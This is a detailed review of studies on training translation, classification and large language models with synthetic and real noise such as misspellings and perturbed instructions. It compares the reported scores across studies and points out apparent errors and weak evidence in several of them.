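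Training on real comments addresses these problems directly. After one pass through 36,000 Reddit examples, Michel and Neubig's English-to-French score rose from 21.8 to 29.7. With 19,000 examples, the French-to-English score rose from 23.3 to 30.3. But the models still failed on very noisy sentences. One translated a French comment about missing the habit of sulking in the underground as "I do not want to be in the metro, it's serious?"

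### Imitating the style of social media

Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, tried to get some of this benefit by making clean text look like Reddit comments. They took a French-to-English model trained on European Parliament proceedings, which are very different from Reddit comments, and trained it further on 100,000 sentences from the same proceedings, altered in one of two ways.

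One rule-based method misspelled words with a probability of 4% by adding or dropping a letter. It also inserted stray small words, swear words and emoticons, with all rates based on Michel and Neubig's counts.

The other method, back-translation, used two other models to translate each French sentence into English and then back into French. Those models had trained on TED talks and Reddit comments. In the tagged version, each training sentence had a label showing whether it came from TED or Reddit. The team could then attach the Reddit label to a parliamentary sentence to get a more informal version back.

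The table shows BLEU scores on the French Reddit comments, before and after final training on about 18,000 real ones.

| Additional training | Before real comments | After real comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 23.7 |
| Clean TED talks | 10.9 | 24.1 |
| Noise made by rules | 13.5 | 25.1 |
| Back-translation, no labels | 18.7 | 24.8 |
| Back-translation, Reddit label | 20.5 | 25.8 |

By itself, rule-generated noise lowered the score by 0.9 points. It helped only once the model had also trained on real comments, and even then the model scored one point higher than with additional training on clean TED talks. With about half as many real comments, the noise improved the score by only 0.2 points.

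One possible reason for the initial loss is that the program added noise to the English translations as well as the French originals. Adding an emoticon to both sides makes sense, because a translator would keep it. But if the program also misspelled the English words, it taught the model to produce misspellings.

Back-translation with the Reddit label raised the score by 6.1 points before the model itself had trained on any real comments. Vaibhav and colleagues attribute the gain to the quality of the generated noise. But the models that generated this noise had trained on real comments, so the method indirectly passes on some of Reddit's vocabulary and style. It also requires a collection of translated comments, and training directly on such a collection scored higher (23.7) than back-translation alone (20.5). Using both scored highest, by about two points.

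This is a real gain, but it hardly supports replacing real data with random errors, because the method that worked needed real comments in the target style. The rules, which needed only error counts from Reddit, failed on their own.

### From small translation models to large ones

Large multilingual translation models and general-purpose language models have largely replaced the models in this dispute, and the newer models translate the Reddit comments better even without noise training. But in 2024, Peters and Martins still called it an open question whether training on synthetic noise helps with natural errors, citing studies with contradictory results.

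Sperduti and Moreo report that research on misspellings declined after large language models appeared. They found many new tests but a lack of new methods for making models more robust, probably because experiments with large models are expensive.

Repeating the original comparison on a large model would also be difficult. Belinkov and Bisk, like Karpukhin and colleagues, could compare noise training with training on clean text, but a model trained on much of the web has already seen huge numbers of real misspellings. Adding random errors might help little, though it might help more in languages with less text online, where the model has seen fewer misspellings.

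Deletion may also no longer be the most useful edit. It helped models that use patterns in neighbouring letters, apparently by training them to handle letters that had shifted position. Most current models process subword tokens, and replacing a letter can break up a token just as deleting one can. A developer training such a model on noisy text would do better to include all four edits than to rely on the German ranking from 2019.

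## Adding noise when large language models are fine-tuned

Instruction tuning is the obvious stage for adding noise to a large language model's training text. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025) tested this on four base models: Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. The noise helped slightly and barely reduced performance on clean text.

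### Six ways to damage an instruction

The training data came from three public collections with 122,806 examples in total. Each example has an instruction, an answer, and often some text that the instruction applies to. The program altered only the instruction, in one of six ways.

| Perturbation | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete stop words | Removes small words such as "the" and "of" | "Translate sentence French" |
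| Shuffle words | Moves 25% of the words | "following the Summarize paragraph" |
| Delete words | Removes 25% of the words at random | "Which has the correct adjective" |
| Replace words | Swaps 25% of the words for guesses by BERT | "previous paragraph" for "given paragraph" |
| Insert words | Adds BERT's guesses between existing words | "easier than to understand" |
| Misspell words | Makes a letter error in 25% of the words | "the givdn paragraphu" |

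Alajrami and colleagues trained five versions of each model, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions altered. The six perturbations were equally common, so misspellings made up a sixth of the noise. Even when all the instructions were altered, only about 4% of their words contained a typo.

The test questions came from MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), Big-Bench Hard (BBH, reasoning puzzles) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). The program altered them in the same six ways. The table gives accuracy on MMLU and BBH. The first column of scores shows the cleanly tuned model on clean instructions, and the other columns show results when every test instruction was altered. On BBH, the models reasoned step by step before answering.

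| Test and model | Clean tuning, clean test | Base model | Clean tuning | Half noisy | All noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen-7B | 74.3 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| MMLU, Llama-8B | 65.8 | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| MMLU, Llama-70B | 78.1 | 68.5 | 71.4 | 71.6 | 72.8 |
| MMLU, Qwen-72B | 85.8 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| BBH, Qwen-7B | 66.8 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| BBH, Llama-8B | 63.0 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 56.8 |
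| BBH, Llama-70B | 81.8 | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| BBH, Qwen-72B | 83.8 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 70.8 |

Most of the gains are well under one point. Llama-70B improved most on MMLU, from 71.4 to 72.8 on noisy questions, but its score on clean questions also rose, from 78.1 to 78.6, so the loss caused by noise shrank only from 6.7 points to 5.8.

The gains are fairly consistent, though. Alajrami and colleagues also tested MMLU without solved examples and BBH without step-by-step reasoning, which makes 16 comparisons between fully noisy and clean tuning. On fully altered instructions, noisy tuning scored higher in 14, the same in one and lower in one, with an average gain of about 0.6 points.

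Repeating the training could still change these results. The study gives standard deviations over three runs, but on clean MMLU questions they are almost all zero, which would be very unlikely if the team had trained each model three times. The runs probably repeat only the test, with new random noise, so the deviations don't measure chance differences between training runs.

Some of the loss may also be impossible to recover. In one BBH question, the program changed "correct adjective order" to "following adjective order", which might make the question hard even for a careful human reader. Llama-70B answered it wrongly even after fully noisy tuning.

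Tao and colleagues report a larger benefit from noise-augmented training, with up to 19% higher accuracy under noise. However, they chose the training noise to suit the kind of error they wanted to protect against.

The study by Alajrami and colleagues can't show whether noisy tuning protects against unseen noise types, because it uses the same six perturbations in training and testing. It covers only English. It doesn't report separate scores for misspelled instructions, so the gain for typos could be larger than the small average gain, or zero.

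### When clean tuning made a model more fragile

The largest gain in the table, for Qwen-7B on BBH, mostly makes up for a loss caused by clean tuning. On clean questions, the base model and the cleanly tuned model scored almost the same (66.7 and 66.8). On fully altered questions, clean tuning lowered the score from 54.9 to 50.6, while tuning with half the instructions altered gave 54.8. Adding noise therefore did not make the model more robust than it was before tuning.

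Instruction tuning clearly made this one model more brittle, as Zhao and colleagues warned it might. But clean tuning raised the other three models' scores on the same test by 1.5 to 2.7 points.

The effect also disappears when Qwen-7B answers directly instead of reasoning step by step. The base model then scored 14.5 on fully altered questions. Tuning on clean data raised this to 43.2 and tuning on half-noisy data raised it to 41.9, so the noise slightly reduced the benefit of tuning.

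Alajrami and colleagues write that the larger models benefited substantially from noisy training instructions, while the smaller ones had inconsistent gains. Their figures show a substantial benefit for Llama-70B but not for Qwen-72B, which gained 0.1 points on MMLU and nothing on BBH when all its training instructions were noisy.

### Scores that do not add up

The GSM8K results contain an error that makes them unusable. The base Qwen-7B model scored 79.9% on clean problems, 12.5% when a quarter of the problems were altered, and 42.7% when all of them were, but more noise should not raise the score. The same pattern appears in every model, including the untuned ones.

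A simple calculation shows that the model does badly on the unaltered problems in the mixed tests. The score on a mixed test is the average of the scores on altered and unaltered problems, weighted by their shares. If the model solves 42.7% of the altered problems, they contribute 0.25 × 42.7 = 10.7 points to its score when a quarter of the test is altered. The unaltered problems contribute the other 1.8 points, so the model solved 1.8/0.75 = 2.4% of them. The same calculation gives 3.1% and 3.9% for the tests with half and three-quarters altered. Yet the model solved 79.9% of the unaltered problems when it was tested on them alone.

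For the same model on MMLU, the calculation predicts 72.9% when a quarter of the questions are altered, close to the measured score of 73.0%. Something therefore probably went wrong with the unaltered GSM8K problems in the mixed tests, either in the prompts or in the scoring. The paper does not explain the GSM8K pattern. There is little reason to believe its suggestion, based on those scores, that small models do better at mathematics when trained with less noise.

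One of the BBH results also looks wrong. After clean tuning, Llama-8B scored 63.0 on clean questions and 63.4 when a quarter of them were altered. Judging by the mixed test, its score on the unaltered questions should have been nearly 66. The model scored 66.2 on clean questions after fully noisy tuning, and most of this apparent gain of more than three points from noise is probably an artefact.

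If both BBH comparisons for Llama-8B are left out, fully noisy tuning changed scores on clean MMLU and BBH questions by an average of only +0.1 points. Noise did not noticeably help these models on clean text, although the paper suggests it sometimes can, and it did not hurt them. Because the gains are small, the best argument for using this method is that it does little harm on clean text.

### Training on instructions that make no sense

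Alajrami and colleagues also trained Llama-8B on one of the collections, GPT4-Alpaca, after shuffling words in every instruction, and tested it on clean questions. The model scored 60.9 on BBH after training on the original instructions, 61.0 with 25% of the words shuffled, and 62.3 with all of them shuffled. The standard deviations are between 0.9 and 1.3 points, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

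Surprisingly, a model can learn from completely scrambled instructions. The team suggests that the noise pushes the model to focus on the meaning of the task rather than particular wordings. The team also mentions a simpler explanation, that the model can often work out the task from the rest of the example. If the input is a long paragraph and the answer is a short version of it, the instruction was probably to summarise. A model may also need to learn little from this data beyond the right form for an answer, because it acquired most of its knowledge in pre-training.

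Either explanation would account for how little noisy fine-tuning harms performance, but neither implies that the model has become good at reading damaged text. If it mostly ignored the instructions during training, it probably learned little about what "givdn" means.

The team also checked for side effects on safety. Qwen-7B and Llama-8B produced less toxic text after tuning on fully noisy instructions, while Qwen-72B produced less after tuning on clean ones. In a separate experiment, Llama-8B trained on the Dolly collection produced toxic text for 87.4% of the prompts designed to provoke it, and for 84.0% when a quarter of the words in each instruction were shuffled.

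### Wrong answers do more harm than misspelled questions

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (April 2026) examines how much damage noise in the training data does. The study fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion) on 10,000 to 20,000 examples per task. It tested every model on clean text, so it does not measure robustness to typos.

In the condition shown here, the program corrupted 40% of the training examples by giving them a wrong answer, putting typos in about 10% of the input's words, or adding grammatical errors at a rate of about 15%. The scores are accuracy for sentiment, F1 for questions about a passage, and BLEU for English-to-French translation.

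| Task and model | Clean | Wrong answers | Typos | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
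| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong answers lowered the score in all nine cases, by up to 37 points. Typos changed it by no more than about two points, except that GPT-2 gained 8.5 points on questions about a passage. That gain is probably a fluke, since the same model scored 34.9 with typos in 30% of the examples.

The table probably overstates the harm from wrong answers that occur at random. Its figure for GPT-2's sentiment accuracy, 75.5%, is from a test in which the program corrupted the most influential examples. In the appendix, accuracy was 82.3% when the program chose the examples at random. Typos made a negligible difference with either method.

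Single training runs can also be misleading. The study trained Llama-2 three more times on sentiment with 40% wrong labels, changing only the random seed. Accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, whereas with clean training it ranged only from 94.0% to 94.5%. Individual differences of a point or two are therefore unreliable, but the broad contrast between wrong answers and typos can be trusted because it holds across three models and three tasks.

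For developers, checking the answers before fine-tuning is therefore much more important than cleaning up misspelled prompts. However, only about 4% of all input words were affected, since 40% of the inputs were altered and a tenth of the words in those inputs had errors. A much higher rate of typos might do more harm.

### Contrastive instruction tuning

In an earlier paper, *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to make models less sensitive to wording without showing them any misspellings. They further trained Alpaca, a 2023 model tuned to follow instructions, on 52,000 examples from 25 datasets, pairing each instruction with a paraphrase.

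The training adds a penalty that compares the vectors the model computes for whole examples. It pulls an example towards the version with the paraphrased instruction, and pushes it away from examples with the same instruction but a different input and answer. If *s*⁺ is the similarity to the paraphrase and each *s*⁻ is the similarity to one of the other examples, the penalty is

−ln [exp(*s*⁺/τ) / (exp(*s*⁺/τ) + Σ exp(*s*⁻/τ))]

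with τ = 0.05. Suppose there is only one other example. If both similarities are 0.9, the penalty is ln 2, or 0.69. If the similarity to the other example falls to 0.8, the penalty drops to 0.13. Small differences in similarity matter because τ is small.

The test used ten datasets with new instructions, in clean and perturbed versions. The table gives average accuracy. "Ordinary tuning" means training on the same data without the penalty.

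| Change to the instruction | Alpaca | Ordinary tuning | Contrastive tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 69.2 | 71.1 |
| Letter errors | 46.3 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| Replaced words | 45.0 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
| Random characters added at the end | 50.4 | 65.8 | 68.8 |
| Paraphrase | 52.7 | 67.9 | 69.4 |

Letter errors lowered the ordinarily tuned model's score by 3.6 points and the contrastively tuned model's by 1.7. This is better than most of Alajrami and colleagues' results, although the training data contained no letter errors. The gain was smallest for paraphrases, the only kind of variation in the training data, probably because they had lowered the ordinarily tuned model's score only slightly.

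The comparison covers only one old model, on tasks that were also in its training data. Most of the improvement over Alpaca came from ordinary tuning on those tasks. The noise was only in the instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the model would read a misspelled passage. Another reason for caution is that *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* later found that aligning a model's internal representations was far less effective than having the model correct the instruction first.

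### A cost on clean prompts for code models

Programming is a harder test of whether noise training has a downside, because a small misunderstanding can make a whole program fail. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six code models separately on one clean dataset and 32 perturbed ones, producing 198 models. The perturbations included typos, changes of case, synonyms and rewritten sentences. The researchers tested the models on clean and perturbed versions of 161 problems from HumanEval and 427 from MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks.

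Fine-tuning on perturbed data usually reduced the performance drop caused by perturbed prompts by about 4% to 6%, with larger benefits for models that were fragile to begin with. But compared with fine-tuning on clean data, it usually lowered pass@1, the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt, by about 1% to 3%.

A made-up example shows why this may not be worthwhile. Suppose a model solves 50% of problems with clean prompts and 40% with perturbed ones, a relative drop of 20%. If noise training lowers the clean score to 48% and the relative drop to 15%, the model solves 40.8% with perturbed prompts. It gains 0.8 points on perturbed prompts and loses 2 on clean ones, so it does better overall only if more than about 70% of its prompts contain errors.

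The test also favoured noise training, because each model was tested on the same level of perturbation (letters, words or sentences) it was trained on. Liu and colleagues did not correct their significance tests for the large number of comparisons. They argue that the comparisons all test the same hypothesis, but some of the individual differences could still be due to chance.

### Noise in reinforcement learning

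After instruction tuning, developers often train the model with reinforcement learning. The model tries to solve problems, and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward, usually for a correct answer. Adding typos to the problems could teach the model to cope with noise, as long as the original answers are still correct.

*DenoiseRL* (2026) adds noise to the reasoning and leaves the problem clean, on the grounds that changing a problem usually invalidates its answer. The model receives the problem together with the beginning of a weaker model's failed solution, and earns the reward only if it recovers and reaches the right answer.

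This argument is too strong for typos. MulTypo and the French benchmark by Yu and colleagues both have rules that usually keep the original answer correct, and a developer could use similar rules to build noisy training problems.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) adds irrelevant documents, old chat histories and misleading passages to the prompt as noise. The model also earns a reward for using the helpful information. This training may do little to help a model handle typos, because learning to ignore an irrelevant document is quite different from learning to read a misspelled word.

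*Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) studies test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps learning from the problems it is asked to solve. It adds noise to problems from three programming benchmarks, using simulated keyboard typos, synonyms and rephrasing by a strong language model. One synonym change replaces "consecutive" with "sequent" to imitate a non-native speaker's choice of words.

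*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that the accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5-thinking-nano on a broad knowledge test fell from 91.3% to 86.5% when 5% of the words contained a typo. In most cases, its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typo. Noticing a typo is evidently not enough to prevent a wrong answer, so rewarding the model for right answers might teach it more than rewarding it for spotting typos.

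### Noise in pre-training

Continued pre-training would let a developer add typos to ordinary text, without needing questions and answers. Few studies seem to have tried this. *At the Edge of Understanding* includes a small, similar experiment with GPT-2 that tests which misspelled texts are most useful for training.

The study used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors down into a small number of active features and rebuilds the vectors from them. When a text is unlike the model's training data, the rebuilt vectors are less accurate and irrelevant features become active. The study combined these two signs into a score, ranked the texts by it and split them into ten equal groups. Training on the high-scoring groups gave a lower final loss on held-out text, excluding the misspelled positions.

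A developer could therefore get more from the same amount of noisy text by choosing the passages that most disturb the model. This resembles worst-case training, but it selects from existing errors instead of searching for new ones. However, the result is about how well a very small model predicts text, and a lower loss may not mean that a large model would answer misspelled questions more accurately.

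Other pre-training research tries to overcome noise in the training data. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) adds a stage of training on artificial sequences before the model sees any real text. The best version then reached a lower loss when the real training text contained corrupted passages or tokens in the wrong order. It also helped with ordinary web text, especially the less informative fragments. This makes a model better at learning from bad data, which may be useful in languages where clean text is scarce, but these results don't show how the finished model handles a user's typos.

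## Whether the protection carries over to new kinds of noise and new languages

Developers can't list every error that users will make, so noise training is much more useful if it protects a model against errors that weren't in its training data. Most studies of fine-tuning can't show whether it does, because they train and test on the same kinds of noise. Other studies differ in what they change between training and testing. Noise can be "unseen" in at least six ways, and each needs its own test.

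| What is new | Example | Test required |
|---|---|---|
| The misspelling | Training contains "batery", a user types "battry" | Divide each word's misspellings between training and test |
| The error rate | Training has errors in 10% of words, a user misspells 40% | Keep the training rate fixed and raise the test rate |
| The type of letter edit | Training deletes letters, a user swaps them | Train on every type but one, then test on that one |
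| The family of noise | Training has typos, a user dictates or writes slang | Leave a whole family out of training |
| The dialect | Training is in standard German, a user writes Swiss German | Test on a dialect absent from the training data |
| The language | The training noise is in English, a user misspells Hindi | Add noise in one language and test on errors in others |

There is good evidence that protection can extend to new misspellings. Karpukhin and colleagues found that training on random edits recovered up to half of the performance lost to real errors. The protection weakened but did not collapse when the French test had a higher error rate than the training text.

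Leaving one noise type out of training and then testing on it is the most informative test for a developer who trains on a mixture, because it shows whether the mixture helps with a new type of error. Researchers have also neglected this test the most. Lee and Lee ran it on their Korean typo detector, but a detector's success does not show that a model answers correctly. Karpukhin and colleagues left out each letter edit in turn but tested on real misspellings, not on the missing edit. Belinkov and Bisk trained on single types and tested on others, mostly with poor results.

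### One type in training, seven in the test

Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021) come closest to a full test in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*. They trained BERT to identify the purpose of a request and label the words that give details, such as a flight's destination. They then trained more versions, each with one type of noise added, and tested every version on all the types. The requests came from ATIS, a set of questions about flights, and Snips, a set of commands for a voice assistant.

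Programs generated the training noise, while people wrote most of the test noise. For example, the training misspellings came from a program that imitates keyboard errors, but the test misspellings were people's real mistakes, so a model couldn't do well just by memorising a list of misspellings. The table shows F1 scores for labelling details in ATIS.

| Added in training | Abbreviations | All capitals | Misspellings | Punctuation | Synonyms |
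|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.0 | 22.7 | 86.5 | 87.8 | 91.0 |
| Abbreviations | 90.8 | 36.2 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 91.6 |
| All capitals | 81.1 | 94.9 | 88.4 | 85.8 | 89.8 |
| Misspellings | 87.8 | 50.1 | 94.6 | 87.1 | 90.7 |
| Punctuation | 77.2 | 14.3 | 85.4 | 93.5 | 89.8 |
| Synonyms | 78.3 | 24.2 | 87.7 | 89.5 | 91.1 |
| Random tokenisation | 83.6 | 38.5 | 92.7 | 84.1 | 88.4 |

Protection seems to carry over between types of noise that affect tokens in similar ways. Misspellings and abbreviations both break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens ("ppl" for "people"). Training on misspellings raised the score on abbreviations by 9.8 points, about three-quarters of the gain from training on abbreviations. Training on abbreviations raised the score on misspellings by a bit less than half as much as training on misspellings did. Extra punctuation leaves the words whole, and training on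 it didn't help with misspellings or abbreviations.

Capital letters partly fit this explanation. BERT's tokeniser splits a word like "WOULD" into "W", "O", "U" and "LD", and training on misspellings more than doubled the score on capitals. Sengupta and colleagues write that no other noise type helps with capitals. Their ATIS figures contradict this claim, but it is nearly true for Snips, where the labelling score on capitals was 5.0 without noise training and about 10 or below after training on any other noise type.

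Random tokenisation put no errors in the training text, so every error type in the test was unseen. On ATIS, it still gave about three-quarters of the gain on misspellings that came from training on them, but it lowered the score on clean requests from 94.5 to 92.8. On Snips, it gained only one point on misspellings and lost three on clean text, so it isn't a reliable substitute for training on misspellings.

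On ATIS requests with synonyms, the model identified the purpose of the request with 76.8% accuracy without noise training, 90.5% after training on synonyms and 91.8% after training on paraphrases. More surprisingly, training on punctuation raised accuracy to 85.6%, even though changes in punctuation contain no information about synonyms. The original model had learned to treat "flight" as a sign of one purpose and "plane" as a sign of another, so any noise that made it rely less on single words would probably have helped. This benefit depends on the model having learned an unreliable association from a narrow dataset. On Snips, synonyms did not reduce accuracy even without noise training.

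The best model overall was trained on a mixture of all the noise types, so the test included no type that was new to it. Leaving out one type at a time during training would have shown whether variety itself protects a model. The human-written test sets are also small, with about 100 to 240 requests each, so differences of a point or two in the table mean little.

### Few such tests on large language models

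Few experiments appear to hold out a noise type when training a large language model, even in 2025 and 2026, and this is the main gap in the case for noise-aware training. Liu and colleagues kept training and test noise at the same level of text, so their results can show whether training on one kind of letter error prepares a code model for another, but not whether training on typos prepares it for reworded sentences. Yan and colleagues used contrastive instruction tuning to train on paraphrases, which roughly halved the performance drop from letter errors, but only in one model from 2023.

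Tao and colleagues tested models on text with random letters and on text with missing words. Models that turn sentences into vectors kept 52% of their performance when 10% of the letters were changed, which damages roughly four words in ten. Training on random letters raised this to 59% but did not help with missing words. For large language models, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far noise shifts the probabilities of the next token. Noise training cut the shift caused by random letters from 0.30 to 0.17, while the shift caused by missing words stayed at about 0.17.

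A smaller shift doesn't guarantee a right answer, so this is only indirect evidence about accuracy. The training also increased the variation between the models' responses to letter noise from about 5% to 12%, so a developer can't assume that training that protects one model will protect another equally well.

*DialAug* (2022) also tested dialogue models on kinds of noise they weren't trained on, for example by training a model on deletions and testing it on reordered text. Models trained with its own method, which mixes up the context of a conversation, did at least as well on deletions and reordering as models trained on those specific changes. Broad variation in training may therefore substitute for training on the test noise, though the test perturbations resembled the ones used in training.

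### Which noise is easy to learn

If some types of noise are easier to learn than others, a developer could choose the training mixture accordingly. In *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) measured how easily four small models learned each of eight types of noise. They gave each text a random label, 0 or 1, damaged some of the texts labelled 1, and trained a model to predict the labels. The damage was the only clue, so a model that predicted well must have learned to recognise it. They called a type of noise more "learnable" if a model needed fewer damaged texts to recognise it.

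Digits in place of letters ("qui3t") and lookalike letters were the easiest types of noise for the models to learn on a set of film reviews. Misplaced spaces and shuffled words were the hardest, with keyboard typos in between. The easier types also did the most harm to models trained only on clean text, with correlations between learnability and robustness of −0.64 to −0.82 across three datasets. Training on the noise also helped most with the easier types, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

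Zhang and colleagues argue that the larger gains are not simply due to more room for improvement. Their correlations can't rule out that explanation, because training can't recover performance that the noise never reduced. They also tested each model on the type of noise it had trained on. Learnability may predict where noise training will help, but there is no evidence yet that it predicts which other types of noise the training will help with.

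Models also seem to struggle to reproduce some noise that is easy to detect. *Can Small Language Models Learn, Unlearn, and Retain Noise Patterns?* (2024) trained small models to answer in altered text. The models reached at most 6.4% accuracy with letter-level noise, while one of them, Google's Gemma, reached 69.7% when writing Hindi in Latin letters.

### Robust contrastive pretraining

Cooper Stickland and colleagues tried to protect models in several languages at once by adding noise before they learn any task. Their method, robust contrastive pretraining, continues the pre-training of XLM-R on pairs of sentences before and after a correction. Most pairs come from Wikipedia's edit history, and the rest from Lang-8, where native speakers correct learners' writing. The loss is the sum of three parts:

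- the usual pre-training loss on the corrected sentence, in which the model fills in a hidden 15% of the tokens
- the same loss on the uncorrected sentence
- a contrastive loss that pulls the vectors of the two versions together and pushes them away from the other sentences in the batch.

The contrastive part is similar in form to the penalty in contrastive instruction tuning. It compares whole sentences, using the average of each sentence's token vectors. Training applies it in both directions, from the clean version to the noisy one and from the noisy version to the clean one.

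After this stage, the team fine-tuned the model on task data in English only and tested it in English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi, with Turkish added for some tasks. On multilingual versions of ATIS and Snips, the model had to identify the purpose of a request and label its details. The other tasks were finding names and inference. A program built the noisy tests by replacing one to four words per text with errors from the Wikipedia lists, up to the share that language experts had found realistic. For inference, it altered at most about 5% of the words, because the texts are long and heavier noise sometimes changed the right answer.

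The table shows average scores on the noisy tests. "English task noise" means adding synthetic noise, such as typos, capitals and abbreviations, to the English task data. The team did this only for ATIS and Snips.

| Task | XLM-R | Noisy pairs, no contrastive loss | Full pretraining method | English task noise only | Full method + English task noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS, purpose | 89.7 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 91.3 | 94.6 |
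| Snips, purpose | 90.5 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 91.6 | 94.5 |
| Inference | 74.4 | 74.8 | 75.1 | – | – |
| ATIS, details | 62.3 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 80.7 |
| Snips, details | 61.6 | 66.7 | 67.7 | 66.4 | 70.2 |
| Names | 69.5 | 72.3 | 72.4 | – | – |

The paper's headline gains are 3.2% on the sentence tasks (the first three rows) and 10 F1 points on the labelling tasks (the last three). These figures use the best version for each task, so they include the effect of the English task noise. The pretraining method alone gained 2.7 and 4.7 points. Using the noisy pairs without the contrastive loss gained 2.5 and 4.4 points, so the contrastive loss that gives the method its name added only about 0.3 points on average, and it slightly lowered the score on two of the six tasks.

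Most of the improvement also appears on clean text. The best versions gained 2.5 points on clean sentence tasks and 7.1 on clean labelling tasks, about three-quarters of the main gains reported on noisy text. In German, for example, the number of irrelevant words that the model labelled as flight details fell from 315 to 21 on noisy requests and from 208 to 19 on clean ones. The team recognises that the method mostly improves the model's representations in general. However, they did not compare it with continuing the pre-training for just as long on corrected sentences alone, so some of the gain may come from extra training rather than from the errors.

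The noise in these tests was not really unseen either, because both the pre-training pairs and the test errors came from Wikipedia edits in the same languages. Cooper Stickland and colleagues note that the two sets of sentences were not identical, but a misspelling common enough to appear in the test had probably appeared in pre-training too. The model had already been trained on German and Hindi errors, and only the task was new to it in those languages.

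English task noise on its own is a better test of transfer between languages, because that version of the model trained on synthetic English noise and faced real errors in other languages. The average score for labelling ATIS details rose from 62.3 to 74.6. English is part of this average, but it can't account for the whole gain. The English score started at 82.2 and could have risen by at most 17.8 points, which would add only 3.6 to an average over five languages. The other four must have gained about 11 points each on average. (The scores for the individual languages actually average 64.3 before noise training, not the printed 62.3. With that figure, they gained at least 8.)

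This is the best evidence here that training on noise in one language can help a model handle errors in another. It would be stronger if the paper gave this version's scores on clean text. The full method improved clean scores so much that English noise may also have helped partly by making the model better at labelling requests in other languages, with or without errors.

### Typos as practice for dialects

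A dialect spelling can look like a typo to a model trained only on the standard language. Aepli and Sennrich (2021), in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer Between Closely Related Languages*, used this similarity to help models process dialects without labelled examples. They fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT to label words as nouns, verbs and so on in one language, then tested it on another that was absent from BERT's pre-training. They deleted, replaced or inserted one random letter in 15% of the training words. The table gives accuracy.

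| Training → test | No noise | Letter noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Close relatives** | | |
| German → Swiss German | 73.1% | 77.1% |
| Finnish → Livvi | 69.3% | 73.0% |
| Finnish → Karelian | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| Swedish → Faroese | 84.8% | 87.6% |
| Icelandic → Faroese | 85.9% | 87.4% |
| French → Old French | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| **More distant pairs** | | |
| German → Faroese | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| German → Livvi | 52.6% | 51.1% |
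| German → Karelian | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| German → Old French | 44.1% | 38.3% |
| French → Livvi | 56.5% | 58.6% |
| French → Karelian | 59.5% | 64.5% |
| French → Faroese | 81.1% | 81.8% |

Training on noisy text improved results for all six close language pairs, by 3.7 points on average. For the distant pairs, the average change was −0.2 points, and individual changes ranged from a loss of 5.8 to a gain of 5.1. A German-only model improved far more on Swiss German, from 50.7% to 72.8%.

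Random edits can imitate differences between closely related languages because many of those differences are small changes to a shared word. Srivastava and Chiang (2023), in *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer*, give the example of "sunny", which is "sonnig" in German and "sunnig" in Swiss German. The tokeniser of a German BERT model splits the first into "sonn" and "ig" and the second into "sun" and "nig", so changing one vowel leaves no token in common. A random edit to "sonnig" has much the same effect. But Swiss German also uses "Wecker" where the German training data have "Alarm", and random edits would not realistically turn one into the other. The more distant two languages are, the more of their differences involve entirely different words.

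Part of the gain comes from context rather than spelling. When trained without noise, Aepli and Sennrich's model tended to label unknown words as names, adjectives or foreign words. It labelled the Swiss German article "d" ("the") as foreign because "d" appeared only in French phrases in the German training text. After training with noise, the model relied more on the surrounding words. This helps with any unfamiliar word, which may be why adding noise to French training data improved results by five points on Karelian, a language with almost nothing in common with French.

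Srivastava and Chiang used much heavier noise. They trained models on one clean copy of the data and one with an error in every word, then tested how well the models identified the purpose of voice commands. They compared the German model with multilingual BERT, which had already been trained on Dutch, Danish, English and Italian but not on the dialects.

| Test language | German BERT | With noise | Multilingual BERT | With noise |
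|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 98.2% | 98.4% | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| Swiss German | 74.9% | 94.6% | 70.7% | 83.5% |
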